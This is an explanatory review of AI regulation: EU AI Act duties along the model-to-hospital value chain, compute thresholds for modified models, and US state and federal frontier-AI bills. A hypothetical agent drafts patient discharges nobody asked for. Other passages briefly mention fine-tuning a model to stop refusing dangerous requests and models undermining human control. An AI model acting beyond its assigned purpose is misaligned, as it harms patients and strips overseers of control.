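A second review concerned automated AI research, where the fear is that models will speed up their own development faster than people can keep it safe. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. A company therefore needs separate evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold and to claim that the risk is low.

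METR had far more access to non-public data for this second review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

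Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks access alone would not solve the problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. An auditor's finding that a company followed its own procedure is less reassuring if nobody has shown that the procedure would find the danger. The objection is strongest for loss of control. For biological and cyber misuse, researchers can at least run trials with people or look at real attacks, even if the results come late.

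### What the AI Office can demand

Until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had to rely largely on cooperation. The main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for this purpose through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers.

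The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the office expects companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, drafted the necessary documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with the rules it covers. The office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

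The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. These channels could supply some of the information that capability tests leave out. For example, a downstream provider may know that people are trying to misuse a product, and an employee may know that a safeguard has stopped working. When a company describes a biological risk as "moderate", the office can ask how many attempts, what added chance of success and how much damage the company assumed. It can test the model to check the added chance of success, but it may have little more evidence than the company does about the number of attempts.

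## Dividing the assessment between model developers and those who build on their models

A model developer knows what data it trained the model on, which requests the model refuses and where it tends to fail, but it can run thousands of tests and still know little about where people will use the model. A hospital using a product built on that model knows its patients and staff, and sees what happens when the product is wrong, but it cannot inspect the training. Often another company made the product without seeing either the original training or the hospital's wards. A full risk assessment needs information from all three.

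### A risk rating for surgery patients

Suppose a health software company takes a general model with 405 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical records and sells the result to hospitals. Before an operation, the program reads the patient's notes and test results and rates the risk of serious complications as high or low. Assume it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

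| | Model developer | Health company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Training data and test results | Fine-tuning data and product design | Patients, staff and other software |
| Knows little about | Products built on the model | The original training | Training at either company |
| Must assess | The model, including any systemic risks | Whether the rating is safe and accurate for its intended patients | Whether the program works properly in daily use |

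The developer's tests may cover weapons and hacking in detail without showing whether the model can judge a patient's fitness for surgery. The health company has to establish whether it can, for example by running the program on old records of patients whose outcomes it knows. As the deployer, the hospital must follow the company's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the program, and monitor its performance.

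This division roughly matches what each party knows, but it works less well when products depend on one another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy think tank CERRE, describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One rates surgical risk. Another factors that rating into the anaesthetic doses it suggests, and a third uses it to set the alarms that warn nurses when a patient gets worse, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The fourth helps allocate beds.

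The risk-rating vendor then updates its program with newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor probably doesn't need a new assessment, because it planned for this kind of update in the original one. But the alarm's vendor tested its product with the old ratings. If the old version rated 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 200 (invented figures), at least 100 patients lose the tighter alarm limits, even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. All four vendors can have valid assessments while the combination becomes more dangerous, and the hospital, which is the only party that sees the whole chain, is the least able to examine its parts.

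### How a customer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current rules on when responsibility moves along the chain. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification to it;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

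The last rule also covers general-purpose systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a company connects to a chat system, sends it CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool, even though it has made no technical changes to the chat system. The health company would be a provider even without this rule, because it sells its own system under its own name.

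The hospital could also become a provider if it substantially modifies the system. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the company assessed its program only for adults and the hospital adapts it for children, the hospital has probably taken on the provider's duties for the new version, including a new conformity assessment.

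Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. The Commission treats a developer's updates to its own model as development of the same model. But for the health company, moving to a newer version could be a substantial modification. CERRE says this depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the change. A company can therefore do a broad assessment at the start or risk having to repeat a narrow one later.

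### What the developer must hand over

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of GPAI models must give documentation to firms that intend to build on them. It must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include:

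- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system that can use it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

This list doesn't include the model's test results. Developers must record those in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request but customers cannot. The health company could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without the file, while the developer could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. A warning that the model "may misread complex tables" is of little use to a company that uses it to read blood test results and needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

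When a customer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the customer, who becomes the new provider. Since July 2026, the text has stated that this includes sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that excludes high-risk uses to keep its general assistant out of the high-risk category may also avoid having to help customers who ignore the exclusion.

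A separate rule is more useful to the health company because it started from a model. Under this rule, providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The current text explicitly names suppliers of AI models. It has no opt-out for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. In June, before the amendments, CERRE found it unclear whether such a supplier might still have to help. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

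Article 25 is one of the delayed high-risk rules, so it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 and may then apply in a weaker form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, allows the Commission to limit several duties, including those in Article 25, for products whose own safety laws provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

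### The one-third rule

The health company is the provider of its *system*, but it could also become the provider of the modified *model*. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

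The original model in this example took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is:

(3.8 × 10²⁵) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using the usual formula of six operations per parameter and token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training on a billion tokens, perhaps 1.5 million pages of text, takes about 0.006% of the original compute, or roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would need about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what the original model was trained on.

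A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For a model without systemic risk trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this lowers the threshold from 2.1 × 10²⁴, a third of the actual compute, to 3.3 × 10²². A customer could therefore become a model provider because the developer kept its compute secret, although the health company would stay below even the lower threshold.

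A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much compute and describes the rule as forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become model providers only in exceptional circumstances.

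### Small changes with large effects

The amount of compute used to modify a model poorly predicts how much its behaviour will change. The small model cited by Erben and colleagues became much better at school mathematics with about 2% of its original compute, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gain in competition mathematics with about a fifth of its pre-training compute. Either change would have fallen below the one-third threshold if another company had made it.

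Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally, because it adjusts weights the model uses for many other tasks. If doctors rarely express doubt in the medical records, for instance, the health company's model might learn to sound certain even when the evidence is weak.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. They know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

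This weakens part of the Commission's case for the rule. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. That suggests the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but if Pacchiardi and colleagues are right, it often cannot.

In the hospital example, the health company still has to test its finished product, which limits the damage. The gap matters more if someone fine-tunes a model with little compute so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, then posts it online. That person would not become a model provider under the one-third rule, and the modified model might have no high-risk purpose, so the Act might not require anyone new to assess it.

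### Measuring the change in behaviour

The study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, one of the six for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how the model's behaviour has changed. Testers could compare the original and modified models' capability profiles, which are sets of scores in four broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists these as attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

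distance = Σ |original score − modified score|

If the original model scores 4.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 4.0 (invented figures) and the modified one scores 4.0, 4.6, 3.2 and 4.0, the distance is 0.4. The study sets no threshold, so a regulator would have to decide how large a distance makes a new model. When successive modifications move the scores in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original. Testers can therefore detect a large change made through a series of small ones, provided they always compare the latest version with the original.

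The other method compares the models' answers question by question. Its measure is called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means the models always give the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

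Suppose both models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both get 80 right, but they choose the same answer on only 70 questions. In the simplest version of the measure, which looks only at the chosen answers, the expected agreement is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.65

CAPA is then about 0.13, which means the two models agree on individual questions only slightly more often than unrelated models would. A doctor who had learned when to distrust the original model would have to learn this again for the other one. Yet if both models were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, their capability profiles would be the same and the distance between them would be zero.

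Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a modified model is legally new, because the Act defines GPAI models by their wide range of abilities. That is reasonable for the legal question, but a hospital would learn more from comparing the original and modified models' answers to medical questions. Capability profiles also leave out what a model tends to do. A model that has stopped refusing to help with weapons may have the same abilities as before. The researchers suggest adding a profile of such tendencies but leave this to future work, a serious omission for anyone concerned about misuse.

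Because full testing is expensive, the study also discusses cheaper substitutes. Researchers could vary one kind of modification, such as storing a model's weights at lower and lower precision, and check whether the size of the modification predicts the change in behaviour. Such experiments could also test the one-third rule, which the Commission set because it expects modifications using this much compute to change a model significantly.

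### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them. The health company can then test the model as much as it likes, and the developer cannot change the model without the company's knowledge. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or block those who misuse it. Although the Commission can ask for a recall, that would not remove the copies people already have.

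Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply the documentation for customers and authorities. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, so a licence that bans commercial use does not qualify. The European Commission considers such models transparent but acknowledges that releasing them may reveal little about their training data. Developers therefore still have to publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. The 405-billion-parameter model in this example was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would normally not be exempt.

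Article 25 is awkward to apply to downloadable models. Its rule on written agreements exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of open-source GPAI models. Read literally, the rule would require a model's developer to make an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on the model, including companies the developer doesn't know about.

The health company could also become responsible for the original model. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider and would have to document how the model was trained, even though it had no part in the training.

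The Omnibus takes open release into account in its new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the system was open source. It would be unreasonable to require developers to fix copies they don't control, but this rule also lets a developer reduce its later duties by choosing a release method that makes later fixes impossible. Thorough assessment before release is therefore especially important for open-weight models.

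### Agents

Companies can change what a model does without altering it, by building an agent around it with new instructions, tools or access to other systems. These additions involve no extra training, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count them as changes to the model, so neither the one-third rule nor the proposed behavioural test would detect them. Someone has to assess the whole agent as a system. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot exempt a high-risk agent by showing that some of its parts are harmless.

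An agent can also take on a purpose that nobody gave it. Suppose a hospital connects a general agent to its email, calendar and patient records, and a manager asks it to free up beds by Monday. The agent reads the surgery ratings, picks three low-risk patients and drafts their discharge papers. The agent's developer sold a general office tool, and the hospital never set it up to make medical decisions. CERRE finds Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because the article assumes that somebody deliberately changed the system's purpose.

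The hospital could have prevented this by limiting the agent's access, much as the OCC suggests for banks. But it would need to know how often the agent takes steps nobody requested, and the developer is better placed to test that.

### Sharing duties and shifting blame

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing the parties into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Separating fine-tuners from integrators is useful because they introduce different hazards, although the health company is both.

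CERRE wants the AI Office to explain which documents and what access developers must give their customers, with examples that engineers can use. It would leave most routine updates alone, but suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Some of CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series that includes this report, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the report's contents. Paul Weiss reported that the Commission expected to issue guidelines in the second or third quarter of 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain.

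CERRE also notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they do. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault may therefore not know which users, such as hospitals, to warn.

The main objection to shared duties is that each party can blame another, and all of their claims could be true. Suppose a patient dies after the program wrongly rates her as low-risk and the ward alarm goes off too late. The developer can say that its usage policy excluded medical decisions. The health company can blame an error in the original model that the documentation did not mention. The hospital can show that it followed the instructions, and the alarm's vendor can say that nobody told it about the new ratings.

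More documentation alone would not solve this, since it could just help each party prove that it had done its part. A better contract would state who tests for each known hazard and who must stop using or selling the product if a test fails. But a small health company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer. It can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the Act, but not merely because the developer offers a bad contract.

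### Supervision after the Digital Omnibus

Responsibility is simpler when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. The original *EU AI Act* let the AI Office supervise such systems but did not give it exclusive authority over them. The amended version on the European Commission's *Article 75* page gives it that authority, and also covers cases where different companies in the same corporate group make the model and the system. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the aim is more coherent and effective supervision, since the Commission already supervises the models.

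There are exceptions for regulated products such as medical devices, for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. The result depends on both the product and who makes it:

| Product | Maker | Supervisor of the product's provider |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Model developer | AI Office |
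| Hiring tool | Model developer's subsidiary | AI Office |
| Identical hiring tool | Independent start-up | National authority |
| Surgery risk rating | Model developer | National authority |
| Surgery risk rating | Independent health company | National authority |

The change lets one regulator examine a model and the developer's own products together, so a company cannot describe its model differently to the AI Office and a national authority. But two identical hiring tools can have different supervisors just because of who owns the companies that make them. The change also adds work for the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

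National authorities still supervise customers outside the developer's corporate group. For example, if an employer uses a developer's own assistant to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

The health company and the hospital would both answer to national authorities, which may need information about the underlying model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get that information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This may help the authority establish what went wrong after a death, but the health company cannot use the procedure to get the same information before it sells the product.

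## Whether rules should attach to uses, models or companies

In the hospital example, the health company has duties under the AI Act because of what its program is for, while the model's developer has duties because of how much compute it used to train the model. Who supervises them depends partly on which company owns the program and which owns the model. Legislators can therefore attach rules to a use, a model or a company, and their choice determines who must assess a risk and when.

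### The case for uses

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating safety as a feature of models. They think that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful question about a model's safety without first specifying where people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary deadline reminder. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A developer that wanted to be certain its model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Other kinds of misuse follow the same pattern. Someone growing a pathogen would mostly ask questions that any biologist might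 ask, and a propagandist can request an accurate summary of real news and add the misleading part afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and website blocklists. They also want model hosts to monitor accounts for misuse. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and treat a later attack as evidence of intent, whereas a model has to respond to each request as it comes.

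The broader sociotechnical case also covers accidental errors. Its supporters hold that harm comes from the way software, people and institutions interact. Suppose a tourist office and an asylum agency use the same translation model, and it turns "I left in March" into "I left in May". The error rate is the same in both places, but a tourist loses nothing, while an asylum seeker may seem to be lying. The asylum seeker needs safeguards outside the model, namely a transcript to check and a human interpreter on call.

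McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and describe it as the traditional approach in engineering, which Khlaaf wants for AI. "Upstream" safety concerns whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

### Ebers's legal objection

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues that a truly risk-based law regulates applications and stays neutral about technology, so that products with equivalent effects get equal treatment. On this view, the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models don't belong in a risk-based law. A GPAI model has no specific application, so it is hard to specify which of its risks are systemic. The Act also defines systemic risk by impact on the market or society, not by the probability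 of a particular harm. Ebers also considers the 10²⁵ threshold a political compromise, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

The European branch of CCIA, a technology trade association, supported the research, although Ebers describes it as independent. Some of Ebers's criticisms are less forceful now because they predate the Code of Practice, which gives providers some guidance on identifying systemic risks and estimating their probability and severity.

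The point about neutrality is harder to answer, because if a small specialised program and a large general model can do the same damage, it is odd to impose extra duties only for the general model. But a law that covered only applications would depend on providers being able to assess the applications they offer, and the health company in the hospital example could not inspect the training of the model it bought.

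Ebers doesn't think the Act's treatment of uses is truly risk-based either. Annex III fixes its categories in advance, with little evidence and no proper weighing of benefits, and it can cover harmless tools used in a listed field. Ebers suggests changes that would keep the rules for models but improve them. The Commission would base the threshold for systemic-risk models on real-world evidence and develop a common method for assessing systemic risks.

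### The case for models

Suppose 400 companies build products on a model that sometimes reveals personal data from its training, and a test for this flaw costs €20,000 (invented figures). If each company runs the test, they spend €8 million in total to find the same flaw, and most of them can't fix it. The developer could run the test once for €20,000 and fix the model for all of them.

Rules on uses also depend on users who obey the law. A bank completes its impact assessment because it wants to stay in business, but someone trying to make a nerve agent won't register that use with a regulator. Criminal law applies to that person, but possibly only after people have died, whereas a duty on the model's developer can take effect before anyone sends the model a request.

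In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour rules on companies but add another argument against relying on users. If a model tends to deceive or blackmail people, that tendency probably comes from its training. Users can rarely detect it and may be its victims.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

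Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions support this. They want developers to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. They still think that refusing to produce any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers.

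That suggests a more useful test than whether the model has enough context. A developer can ask how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent. If a share p of some type of request is malicious, then:

legitimate requests refused per malicious one = (1 − p) / p

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 requests for an email is for phishing and one in five requests for nerve agent instructions is malicious. Refusing all such requests would block 9,999 harmless emails for each phishing email, but only four legitimate nerve agent requests for each malicious one. Most people would reject a blanket refusal for email but accept one for nerve agents, especially given how many people one attack could kill.

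Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most misuse looks more like the email case. They also doubt that pre-release testing can show whether someone could misuse a model, because someone always could. They would use such tests to give others early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. But a developer that finds a hacking ability it can't remove has to admit that it is releasing a model people can use for hacking, so it may prefer not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead the testing.

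### The case for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful AI. (Ball later joined the White House science and technology office.) They compare AI with drugs and banking. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it goes on sale. Regulators largely supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their products and new kinds of attack keep appearing.

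Besides the difficulty of measuring compute, they object that model-based rules require someone to decide when a model is new, although developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing ones. A company-based law could avoid this decision by requiring a developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is building or running.

Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a hostile state steal a powerful training method. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is skilled at working autonomously and a weaker one has dangerous knowledge about pathogens that the first lacks. Testing each model separately could miss this danger.

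A law could use dangerous abilities instead of compute to determine which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now, because researchers still disagree about how to measure such abilities and because developers would have a reason not to look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about testing but reach a different conclusion about what to regulate.

Their case against use-based rules relies heavily on HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Because the bill defined a decision very broadly, they argue, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to have a chatbot help with the job description.

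The example is a little unfair because the employer is a small business, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write elsewhere in the paper that the bill exempted small businesses. A better-drafted law could also avoid some of the problem, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do by exempting some help with job descriptions. But each exemption adds another boundary for employers to understand.

### The billion-dollar trigger

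Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The work must be intended to produce models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. They offer this only as an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

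Four invented companies show how it would work:

| Company | Yearly spending on general AI | What it makes | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $6 billion | One of the most capable models | Yes |
| Latecomer | $1.5 billion | A mediocre chatbot | Yes |
| Carmaker | None, but $3 billion on driving software | Software that only drives cars | No |
| Start-up | $60 million | A small model that is excellent at finding security flaws | No |

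The carmaker falls outside the rules because of how research is defined, not because of its size. A regulator would therefore still have to judge what counts as general AI, though judging a research programme is probably easier than judging every model.

Whether covering the latecomer matters depends on the duties that follow. Publishing its safety procedures would take the company little effort, but waiting months for a licence for a mediocre chatbot would be a serious burden with little benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, with possibilities ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as nuclear plants receive.

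Start-ups are a more serious problem for company-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, and admit they don't have "any very good answer" for regulating those models. They fear that strict limits on possessing or using them would threaten personal liberty. They mainly suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of the most advanced AI.

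Falling costs would widen this gap. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $1 billion to build, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be about $37 million, which the start-up could afford while remaining far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is plausible if the aim is to identify the leading companies, but not if it is to cover everyone who can build a dangerous model.

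A company might also try to evade the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

Accounting rules could also discourage safety work. If safety research counts toward the $1 billion threshold, a company that has spent $990 million has a reason to postpone a $20 million safety programme. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for addressing such problems, partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk. The EU already leaves safety testing out of its compute count.

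Compute thresholds used to function partly as a company-based trigger, because only large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Caputo (2025) argues that this let regulators follow those companies without placing the burden on users, but that the approach weakens as companies rely less on scaling up pre-training. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that progress in pre-training sped up in 2026, which complicates this argument. But a developer can still build a strong small model cheaply by distilling a large one.

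### California, New York and Illinois

State laws base their rules on features of both models and companies. California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of compute to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost requirement because critics warned that, as compute prices fell, the bill would otherwise cover many ordinary models. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

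Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, which favours rules on uses. He also objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Neither compute nor company size would identify such models, so this objection favours a capability test.

Its successor, SB 53, focuses more on companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, presented SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The law, enacted in September 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but reserves its heavier duties for developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

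New York's legislature used spending instead of revenue in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The original version is still a useful comparison because it dealt explicitly with distillation:

| Law | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute | Any developer of such a model |
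| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model using over $5 million of compute | Over $100 million spent in total on compute to train such models |

Revenue and spending thresholds can cover different companies. A new laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion on research and sells nothing would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold but would have no revenue under SB 53. That laboratory might be especially worth watching, since nobody outside it would be using its models and noticing problems.

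Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. All three require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The Center for Data Innovation warns that definitions of the most advanced models may diverge further. The EU can change its thresholds by delegated act, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would address small but dangerous models more directly than a spending trigger, but it would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability.

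### The proposals before Congress

Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI in early December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They don't give numerical thresholds for the bills, but their account shows what would set off the main duties:

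| Proposal | What sets off the main duties | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model, which needs approval first | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Planned internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government staff inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Developing advanced models, with duties in the July version varying by developer size | Independent organisations |

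*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July. They wanted oversight to focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act is the most clearly model-based of the three, because it would license models one by one. In effect, it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the administration regularly prevents companies from releasing advanced models, using "unspecified criteria". Because these criteria are unpublished, developers can't plan around them as they could around even a flawed compute threshold.

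The SAFE AI Act starts from models but regulates much of what their developers do. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they invest in developing them, and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

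These proposals give much less weight to how AI is used than European rules do. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that an earlier federal draft, circulated in June, focused on frontier developers and did not directly cover most deployers.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators sets a lower compute threshold, classifying models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The investor David Sacks warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", which amounts to asking for a company-based limit.

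Covering more companies doesn't necessarily make a law stricter. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

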